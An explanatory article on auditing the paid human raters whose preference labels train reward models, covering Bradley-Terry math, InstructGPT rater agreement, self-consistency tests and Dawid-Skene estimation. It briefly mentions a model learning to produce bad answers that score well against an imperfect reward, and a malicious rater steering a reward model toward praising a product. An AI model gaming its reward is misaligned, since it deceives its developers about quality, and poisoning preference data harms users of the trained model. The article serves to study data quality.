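# Auditing the human raters whose judgments train AI models

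## How human judgments train a model, and what auditing the raters means

Developers train many AI models partly on the judgments of paid raters, whom companies also call "annotators", "labellers" or "data workers". A rater reads a request and two answers a model has written, then picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. With enough preference labels, a developer can adjust the model so that its later answers resemble the ones raters picked. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

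Raters make mistakes, have biases, get tired and sometimes disagree with each other for good reasons. A rater audit is a planned check of how reliable their judgments are. It can assess raters as a group, for example by measuring how often any two of them agree. It can also track each rater individually and store measurements such as error rate, bias, speed and change over time in a rater profile.

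### What happens to one label

OpenAI's researchers asked a model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Suppose output A says the pumpkin will almost certainly burst, and output B says nobody can predict the result because too many factors matter. The rater picks B, perhaps because the instructions told raters to reward caution.

The developer uses this label, with thousands of others, to train a reward model, which predicts how highly raters would score an output. The reward model takes in a prompt and an output and returns one number, the reward. The rater never supplied a number, only a choice, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the idea that each output has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and that the chance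 of a judge preferring A to B is A's share of the two strengths: p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Now write each strength as e raised to the power of the reward r, so that rewards can take any value, and divide top and bottom by A's strength:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels. The pumpkin label therefore pushes B's reward up relative to A's.

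In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because optimising hard against an imperfect reward tends to produce bad answers that score well. Raters don't have to read any of these answers. A label about a pumpkin can still change how the model answers questions about mortgages, if the reward model has learned to score hedged answers higher in general.

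The formula has no symbol for the rater. Suppose 100 people judge the same pair and 90 prefer A. The best-fitting reward gap is the logarithm of 90/10, about 2.2. If 20 of those people had instead clicked at random, the expected count for A would drop to 82 and the gap to about 1.5. But the split would also be 82 to 18 if all 100 judged carefully and 18 of them preferred B, and the reward model would learn the same gap. Some statistical models give each rater a separate parameter, but the standard loss has none. Some teams calibrate labels rater by rater before training, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), though they do not always document or share how they decide to do it.

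Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the assumptions behind the standard pipeline: each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the labels recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They accept that this works tolerably well when one answer is plainly better. They also accept a common defence of noisy labels, that a rater who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which is fine to train on. But they object that the same 75% can come from a rater who has no preference at all, or from one who is responding to the order of the answers or the wording of the question. The Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish between these cases.

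### InstructGPT as a worked case

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model that followed instructions better than its predecessor GPT-3, is old for this field but still useful here because OpenAI published so much about its raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how often each candidate's answers matched their own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, with a soft cutoff score of 6 out of 7, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers used an anonymised version of the data to make their selection.

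The raters who passed the screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. There is therefore little reason to credit the screening for the agreement, although a test built around sensitive content may have had benefits that an agreement rate does not measure.

Two people choosing at random between two outputs would agree 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work on summaries in which researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which suggests that careful people disagree on roughly a quarter of such comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had reported much lower figures for an earlier project, in which the researchers matched Scale AI's raters on 38% of items in one task and 46% in another, where random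 guessing would have given 25%. The researchers said that such comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the outputs are similar, and that this made quality control difficult for the vendor.

Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that swapping one batch of similar raters for another changes little. It is much weaker evidence about any single rater, because each group combined the judgments of about eight people, which hides individual habits.

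### Who the raters are in 2026

Forty contractors would now be a very small workforce. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages more than $130 a day each. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that 80% of the contractors the company hired in 2025 were US-based; some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more.

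Mercor is one of several companies that supply raters to AI laboratories. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) also names Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, and describes them recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) adds the platforms Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, and calls such firms labour middlemen for clients like OpenAI and Meta. Other data workers earn far less. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by the union and the advocacy group TechEquity. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and they worked for what the report calls "complex webs of contractors".

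Hiring raters through a vendor splits the information an audit needs between the vendor and the laboratory. The vendor recruits the raters, pays them and can drop them, while the laboratory sees how their labels affect the model. To find out whether one rater's labels are going wrong, the laboratory may have to ask the vendor, whose business is selling those labels.

People also supply a smaller share of the feedback than they did in 2022. A program can test a model's code or check its answer to a mathematics problem, and an AI model can grade outputs against written principles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training data that other models generated, and later training towards the values in a written constitution. It also states that the company still engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation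 and adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave).

Human raters are left mostly with work that no program can mark. Fortune reports that Mercor's contractors use detailed rubrics to grade a model's financial memos and legal briefs. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes reporters hired to judge whether text is clear, accurate and well structured. Human labels can also have a wider effect than they used to, because if a developer tunes or checks an AI rater against human judgments, a fault in those judgments can affect every score the AI rater gives.

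### Four ways for raters to differ

An audit has to sort out at least four things that look alike in a pile of labels.

Inconsistency is when one rater gives different answers to the same question for no reason related to the question. For example, a rater might pick A from a pair on Monday and B from the identical pair on Thursday. Often the rater never had an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who scores a routine greeting very differently from one time to the next. Like the random clickers above, inconsistent raters add noise to the reward model but don't bias it in any particular direction.

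Bias is a steady tendency in a rater's judgments that is unrelated to the quality the developer asked about. A rater who always prefers the longer output, whatever it contains, is consistent but biased. Collecting more labels from this rater makes the problem worse, because it reinforces the reward model's tendency to score longer outputs higher. A rater who marks everything a point too low distorts scores on a scale of 1 to 7, but this bias cancels out in pairwise choices, which depend only on the difference between the two outputs.

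Fatigue is a decline in care as the work goes on. For example, a rater might check every date in a model-written biography in the first hour, but by the sixth hour just pick whichever version reads more smoothly. The later labels might look inconsistent or biased, and an auditor needs to know the order and timing of the work to see that the same rater was careful earlier in the day.

Two careful, consistent raters can also honestly disagree. A user writes that they have just lost their job. One rater prefers the answer that lists steps for claiming benefits, and another prefers the one that offers comfort first. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to a second and actionable to a third. They distinguish this from a clash of values, since people who read an instruction differently may want the same things. The sensible fix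 for differing readings is to rewrite the instruction. Neither kind of disagreement involves an error, but a careful, consistent rater who dissents from the majority can have the same agreement rate as a careless one.

### Whether to profile raters, and how

A developer can do a good deal about all this without profiling individual raters. Clearer instructions help, and so does paying several people to judge each pair, which Ouyang and colleagues suggest as a way to find the prompts on which their raters disagreed. So deciding whether to profile individuals at all comes before deciding which items to use, what to record, how long to keep it, and what may happen to a rater because of it.

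The main argument for profiling raters is that one person can contribute so many judgments. Had InstructGPT's 40 or so raters shared its 33,207 reward-model training prompts evenly, each would have handled about 830. Ranking four to nine outputs yields between 6 and 36 pairs, so each rater would have supplied roughly 5,000 to 30,000 comparisons, and for cost reasons most comparisons had only one rater. A malicious rater could favour every answer that praised a certain product, with nobody to contradict them on most of those pairs, and the reward model could learn to score such answers highly. The choice of raters can also change the majority judgment. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority judgment on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, though a flip alone does not prove that the smaller pool was right. Errors that many raters share do not average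 out either. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much, on the pumpkin question among others, partly because they had told raters to reward humility. This is a better argument for auditing than for profiling, because comparing raters with each other does not reveal a bias they all share, and the suspected fault here was in the instructions.

Profiling raters can harm their privacy, their income and the quality of their labels. A profile records a person's pace and lapses and, where the prompts are political or moral, something close to their opinions. It is more intrusive if it draws on activity records such as keystrokes and screen recordings, which raters and platforms already fight over. Losing work over a bad score could be hard on many raters, since 86% of those in the Communications Workers of America survey worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.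 The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an essay excerpted by Longreads, recounts being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Josh Dzieza, in a report for The Verge also excerpted by Longreads, writes that decent earnings depend on satisfying each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Scoring can also distort what it measures. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes a common screening practice in which developers keep only the raters who agree closely with experts. Raters who know or guess this have a strong reason to conform by giving the expected answer, so agreement rates can rise without the labels becoming more accurate.

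## Measuring whether a rater agrees with themselves

The cheapest way to check a rater is to show them an item they have already judged and see whether they give the same answer, which requires neither a second rater nor a known correct answer. The rater's self-consistency is the share of repeated items on which their answers match. Medical researchers often report this figure, but people who build language datasets rarely do. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it.

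### Planting repeats, rewordings and swaps

A repeated item is a prompt and pair of outputs that the rater has already judged, put back into their queue unmarked. Suppose the prompt asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. Output A gives steps for spraying it, and output B recommends calling a professional. If the rater chooses A the first time and B the second, the repeat reveals the change but doesn't show whether they changed their mind, misread one of the outputs, or never had a preference.

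A reworded item keeps the substance but changes the language. The auditor can reword the prompt ("What's the best way to deal with a wasps' nest?") or the question the rater has to answer. Ghafouri and colleagues consider "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" a fair pair. "Accurate" and "accurate and complete" are not a fair pair, because the second version adds a criterion. If a rater answers exact repeats consistently but not reworded items, the wording is probably affecting their answers.

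A swapped item repeats an earlier comparison with the two outputs on opposite sides, which catches raters who favour one side of the screen. A rater who always clicks left would score 100% on exact repeats and 0% on swapped ones, while a rater who clicks at random would score about 50% on both, so an auditor needs some repeats of each kind. A rater who reverses a preference on a swapped item has clicked the same side twice, so the auditor can also check whether the reversals favour one side. If a rater with no side preference makes six such reversals, the chance that all six fall on the same side is only 1 in 32.

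Counting how often raters choose the left or right response takes less work than repeating comparisons with the responses swapped, but the result is harder to interpret. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in favour of whichever response came second, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of model outputs in several languages, avoided this problem by duplicating 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped. Its human raters were over 90% consistent on average, so a large position effect on those tasks is unlikely.

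### How far apart to space them

A rater who sees a repeated item too soon may answer from memory, while after too long a gap their view may really have changed. The papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed used gaps from a few minutes to a year, and 15 of the 56 didn't give enough detail to work out the gap. Two of the papers tested the effect of time directly, one over minutes to days and the other over one week to a month, and both found that people became less consistent as the gap grew. An auditor who compares two raters therefore has to give them similar gaps.

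Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and in a different session where possible. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater, drawn at random from each type of content. For datasets where quality matters most, they suggest repeating 20–30% of items after one to two weeks. They offer these numbers as starting points. Twenty items might take less than an hour, and a rater could easily remember a strange output for that long, so a repeat on another day is a better test.

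Repeating items adds only a modest cost for raters who judge many items. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgments, or 100 per rater, and $250 to the $5,000 budget. But a rater who judges only 200 items would see 10 repeats at that rate, which is too few to support an individual score.

### How often people change their answers

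People change their answers more often than most training pipelines allow for. Abercrombie and colleagues asked 16 people to label 200 short texts, 50 for each of four tasks such as spotting offensive language, and then to label them again two weeks later. On average, they gave the same label 74.2% of the time. The researchers picked texts that earlier raters had disagreed about, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary texts.

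The 16 raters' consistency scores ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. With 200 repeats each, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 3 points even if all 16 had been equally consistent. Much of the difference between the best and worst rater could therefore be luck.

The test closest to RLHF comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which asked people to choose between two chatbot answers to their own past questions. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". That gap makes sense but could be chance with so few repeats, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" instead of to the other answer. Still, people changed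 their judgment on about a third of the pairs, even though they knew as well as anyone what they wanted from the answers.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger study that asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. People departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were less stable when they found the choice hard and when they weighed more factors. People who took longer to answer were also slightly less stable, which is some evidence against treating inconsistency as a sign of carelessness.

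How consistently raters agree with themselves depends heavily on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they later saw the same pairs in reverse order, every repeat rating fell within one point of the original. This is a loose standard, since random clicking would meet it 52% of the time, but random clicking would not meet it on every repeat. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

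### What Ghafouri and colleagues found

Most preference datasets contain no planted repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the answers on a slider from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100.

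Ghafouri and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and paired prompts with similar embeddings that the same rater had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the score shifts within a rater. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. They also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, and conclude that inconsistency is routine and not due to a few bad raters.

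These rates probably overstate the problem, because similar prompts can deserve different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater was scoring different responses. The 56.4% figure is even less reliable. It seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs in the paper's appendix. PRISM shows a rater up to four models' answers to the same opening prompt, and four answers make six pairs, so its 8,011 conversations could supply up to about 48,000 pairs that match only on the prompt. If the pool consists largely of these, the figure mostly shows that raters gave different scores to different answers, as they were supposed to.

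PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. For example, asking what personal details a school records about its pupils is more invasive than asking how it records grades. Going by the percentages in their appendix, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the rater scored the worse prompt clearly higher, as they should have. After the researchers accounted for the expected direction, 11.6% of the observations remained strongly inconsistent.

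The other three pairs were rewordings of the same request, and for these, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Raters on average also scored the first version higher, by 15 points, so many of them may have seen a difference between two requests that the researchers considered equivalent.

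The best evidence is the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. One rater saw a model answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A stable preference seems unlikely to explain this. The scale might explain some of it, because PRISM raters scored several answers side by side, and the other answers could have been better on one occasion than another. Kirk and colleagues accept that their slider adds some noise within each person's scores. Asking raters to choose between two fixed outputs would avoid both problems.

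Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories:

- **Non-attitudes (25 cases, 57%)**: the rater had no real preference to report, as with the greeting.
- **Constructed preferences (14 cases, 32%)**: the rater put a judgment together on the spot from whatever came to mind. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced one day and evasive the next.
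- **Measurement artefacts (4 cases, 9%)**: the rater misread or misunderstood something. One gave 47 and then 1 to an output that just repeated the prompt.
- **Genuine but unsettled views (1 case, 2%)**: the rater seemed to care about the question without having made up their mind.

The 57% figure comes from 44 cases, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The sorting also depended on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They put all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, in the first category, which follows almost directly from how they defined that category. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, their results can't show how common non-attitudes are among raters' answers in general.

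### Filtering out the less consistent raters

To study the effect on harm judgments, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores were about as scattered within a theme as across the whole dataset, which they took as a sign of weak or missing preferences.

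Raters' age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological measures barely predicted this ratio, so a developer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. The variance between themes was more than four times the variance between raters, so two raters who work on different themes may get different consistency scores because of the themes alone.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so filtering them out would make the pooled judgments stricter as well as less noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the line between harmful and harmless. The appendix reports that 17 verdicts flipped when they used only the more consistent half, and 11 when they used only the less consistent half.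 The paper's headline figure of 18.6% seems to add the two, since 28 of 150 prompts is 18.7%. Removing the less consistent raters flipped about 11% of verdicts. Li and colleagues had deliberately filled the dataset with borderline prompts, where verdicts flip easily.

It isn't clear that the filtered verdicts were better. PluriHarms contains mild and severe prompts on the same themes, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. A rater who gives at least 90 to anything that mentions self-harm would look more consistent by this measure than one who gives 20 to a worried parent's question and 95 to a request for methods. The first rater would also look stricter, so raters like these could account for some of the link between consistency and strictness.

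Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one. Keswani and colleagues did train models on individual people's kidney choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. With a single model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. These gaps don't prove that unstable raters made the models worse, because each model was tested on more answers from the same people, and even a well-trained model can't predict random variation in their answers.

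### What one rater's score can support

Suppose a rater reverses their judgment on 6 of 30 repeated items. Their self-consistency is 24/30, or 80%. Because thirty repeats is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 63% to 90% by the Wilson method, which suits small samples. That range is too wide to tell whether the rater is among the most or least consistent in the workforce.

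An 80% score doesn't mean that 20% of the rater's labels are wrong. Suppose the rater has a stable preference on every item, and each answer matches it with probability q. Two answers agree if both match the preference or both miss it. If the errors are independent, then:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8

This gives q ≈ 0.89, so about 89% of the rater's answers match their stable preference. The same formula helps compare studies that count changes differently. Keswani and colleagues measured departures from a person's usual answer, and a 20% departure rate means two answers would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports the same figure for chatbot answers.

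The independence assumption is often doubtful. Suppose 18 of the 30 pairs have an obvious winner and the other 12 are toss-ups. A rater who is perfect on the first 18 and has no preference on the other 12 would also average 6 reversals. Down-weighting all of this rater's labels would waste the good ones. It would make more sense to stop collecting labels on toss-ups or let raters call them ties. Changes can also follow a pattern. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then do it again months later. The labels changed, but the two readings had much the same sequence of roles, shifted by one step. That shift would look like random error in a simple agreement rate.

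An auditor who scores many raters at once can also flag some of them by chance. Suppose a vendor has 500 raters, each with a true self-consistency of 90%, and it gives each rater 30 repeats and flags everyone who scores 80% or lower. A rater would make three reversals on average, but has a 7.3% chance of making six or more, which is enough to be flagged. The vendor would flag about 37 raters who are just as consistent as the other 463. With 15 repeats each, it would flag about 92, and with 100 repeats, about one.

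If the pool also included 25 raters whose true self-consistency was only 70%, the same test with 30 repeats would flag about 23 of them, along with 37 steady raters. If the flagged raters then took a second set of 30 repeats, about 3 of the 37 steady raters would fail again, compared with about 21 of the 23 unsteady ones. A low score on a first test is therefore a good reason to retest a rater before taking any other action.

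### Consistent raters can still be wrong

A rater can get a high self-consistency score by following a bad rule. A rater who always picks the longer output will score 100% on repeated, reworded and swapped items. So will a rater who believes a popular myth about wasps and marks down every output that contradicts it. A more careful rater who weighs accuracy against tone and completeness will probably score lower, as the people who weighed more factors did in the kidney study. A developer that rewards self-consistency alone may therefore favour simple rules over careful judgment.

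Raters who interpret "helpful" differently can also pass all of these tests, as long as each rater's interpretation stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria and replacing broad words like "helpful" with specific ones such as "accurate" and "complete".

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that raters who disagree with each other probably hold different views if each is consistent over time, but that if they are also inconsistent over time, the item is probably ambiguous or the work poor. The researchers tested this by having experts label the disputed items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts struggled to agree with each other, and their labels didn't significantly match the pattern of agreement. To find out whether a consistent rater is mistaken, an auditor needs evidence beyond that rater's own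 answers, such as items with known answers or other raters' judgments of the same items.

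## Estimating each rater's errors and leanings from shared items

Known-answer items provide the most direct outside evidence. The developer fixes the correct answer in advance and mixes the item, unmarked, into the rater's work. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and one output gives Canberra while the other gives Sydney. A rater who prefers the Sydney output has misread it, guessed or failed to check. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring raters on such "gold" items as the default on many platforms.

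Ten two-option items are enough to catch most random clickers, who have a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more right. Higher scores are harder to interpret. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a model in which a rater works carefully on a share θ of the items and clicks at random on the rest. If the right answer is obvious to anyone who looks, the rater's accuracy is θ + (1 − θ)/2. Under this model, a rater who gets 85% right has been careful on about 70% of the items.

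Known-answer items tend to be easy because their answers have to be beyond dispute. FaceAge, a dataset in which people judged which of two faces was older, used pairs with a large age gap and removed raters who failed them. This catches inattentive raters but reveals little about how well the others can tell a 41-year-old from a 44-year-old. Hard preference items often have no undisputed answer, and if the researchers supply one anyway, the rater's score measures agreement with the researchers. Many projects also have no stock of known-answer items, and raters must be paid for the time they spend on them. Auditors therefore rely heavily on shared items, which several raters judge without anyone knowing the answer.

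### Agreement rates, kappa and alpha

Counting how often two raters agree on shared items is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In the table below, two raters judge the same 100 outputs as harmful or harmless. They disagree equally often in each direction, so each rater calls the same number of outputs harmful.

| Both answer "harmful" | Both answer "harmless" | Disagree | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
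|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the last row, each rater flags five outputs, and they never flag the same one. Two people who each flagged 5% of outputs at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so these raters do slightly worse than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

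A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, where expected disagreement is calculated from all the raters' pooled answers. It works with any number of raters, allows for missing answers, and can count a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7.

Correcting for chance agreement is simple for pairwise choices if the developer randomizes the side on which each output appears. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The InstructGPT raters' 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.45.

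Skewed answers can also make kappa hard to interpret, because if almost every item deserves the same score, kappa depends on the few that don't. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed scores that 15 raters had given to news summaries for OpenAI. On factual accuracy, pairs of raters gave the same score out of 7 in 68.5% of cases, yet a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was only 0.50. They attribute the low kappa to skewed scores, since most raters gave many 7s.

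A high alpha doesn't prove that a question worked. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine language models answer questions about social media comments on five-step scales. Alpha reached 0.758 on a question about violence, although the models did not use the five steps in a sensible order. These raters were models, but human raters can also all misuse a scale in the same way.

Each of these figures depends on more than one rater, so a careful rater who shares items with careless ones will get a low agreement rate. To score individuals fairly, an auditor has to estimate who was right.

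### Dawid and Skene's method, step by step

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates without knowing the true answers. The method estimates the answers and the error rates together, using each to improve the other. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference labels.

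Each rater gets a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the rater is to give each answer for each possible true answer. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the matrix can distinguish a rater who catches nearly every harmful output but flags many harmless ones from a rater who flags few harmless outputs but misses many harmful ones. Huang and colleagues allow three answers (the first output is better, the second is better, or they tie), so their matrices can also show which raters choose ties to avoid committing themselves.

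The calculation runs as follows:

1. Make a first guess at the true answer to each item, for example from the share of votes.
2. Treat those guesses as fractional counts and use them to estimate every rater's confusion matrix and how common each true answer is.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true answer for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

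Suppose three raters judge six outputs:

| Output | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Chance of harmful, from votes | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | harmful | harmful | harmless | 67% | 88% |
| 3 | harmful | harmful | harmful | 100% | 98% |
| 4 | harmless | harmless | harmful | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | harmless | harmless | harmless | 0% | 2% |
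| 6 | harmless | harmful | harmless | 33% | 22% |

The vote shares add up to 3.33 harmful outputs and 2.67 harmless ones. Rater 1 answered "harmful" on outputs 1, 2 and 3, whose harmful shares total 2.67, so Rater 1's estimated rate of catching harmful outputs is 2.67/3.33, or 80%. The same calculation for harmless outputs gives 87.5%. Rater 2 gets 90% on harmful outputs but 62.5% on harmless ones, and Rater 3 gets 70% and 75%.

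Now take output 6, which only Rater 2 called harmful. Multiply the overall share of harmful outputs (3.33/6, or 0.556) by the chance that each rater would have answered as they did if the output were harmful. Then do the same for harmless:

- Harmful: 0.556 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.030
- Harmless: 0.444 × 0.875 × 0.375 × 0.75 = 0.109

The probability that the output is harmful is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.109), or 22%. Output 4 had the same two-to-one vote, but its probability is only 11% because Rater 2 answered "harmless". Rater 2 misses only 10% of harmful outputs, so that answer is strong evidence that the output is harmless.

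A second pass raises Rater 1's rates to 89% and 95% and lowers Rater 3's to 65% and 67%. With more passes, the estimates eventually imply that Rater 1 is never wrong. This happens only because Rater 1 was on the winning side of every vote, and six outputs are too few to justify that conclusion. Huang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. Most of the raters with extremely low reliability scores had labelled very few items.

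Each pass makes the observed answers more probable under the model, but the calculation can stop at a local optimum instead of the best overall solution. The result can therefore depend on the starting guess, and items with known answers can provide a better one than a vote.

### How much each vote should count

If a rater is equally accurate whichever answer is true, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the method amounts to a weighted vote. A rater who is right with probability p gets the weight log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 0.85 at 70%, and 0 at 50%.

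Suppose the 90% rater picks output A and two 70% raters pick B. A leads by 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.50, which the sigmoid function converts to a 62% chance that A is the better output. A third 70% rater picking B would reverse the result and give B a 59% chance.

A rater who is right only 10% of the time gets a weight of −2.20. Once reversed, their answers are as informative as the 90% rater's. In a 2010 paper on quality management on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, Panos Ipeirotis, Foster Provost and Jing Wang argued that raters should get credit for how useful their answers are after correction, because an auditor can correct a steady bias but not random error.

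Many biases are only partly correctable. A rater who marks harm one level too high on a five-level scale is easy to correct, except at the top, where true 4s and true 5s are both marked 5. Or suppose half of all outputs are harmful, and a strict rater flags every harmful one but also 40% of the harmless ones. An output this rater calls harmless is certainly harmless, but a flagged output has only a 71% chance of being harmful, and no correction to the rater's answers can show which flagged outputs are harmless.

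Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, tested the idea on simulated experts. They trained a reward model together with one trust value per expert, from −1 to 1. With three reliable experts and one who reversed every preference, trust averaged about 0.84 for the reliable experts and −0.84 for the reversed one, whose answers the method could flip and learn from. A random expert ended up near zero. An expert who reversed preferences only some of the time also ended up near zero, because unpredictable reversals can't be undone.

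### Pairwise choices and individual leanings

Dawid and Skene's method treats every item as a separate question. Preference labels contain more structure, because the same output can appear in several comparisons, and beating a strong output means more than beating a weak one. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013), uses this structure by adding a rater to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each rater gets a number η between 0 and 1:

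P(rater prefers A to B) = η × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

Here η is the chance that the rater reports the preference implied by the shared rewards instead of the opposite one. If a pair has a reward gap of 2.2 in A's favor, the ordinary formula gives A a 90% chance of being picked. A rater with η = 0.9 picks A 82% of the time, one with η = 0.5 picks at random, and one with η = 0.1 picks A 18% of the time.

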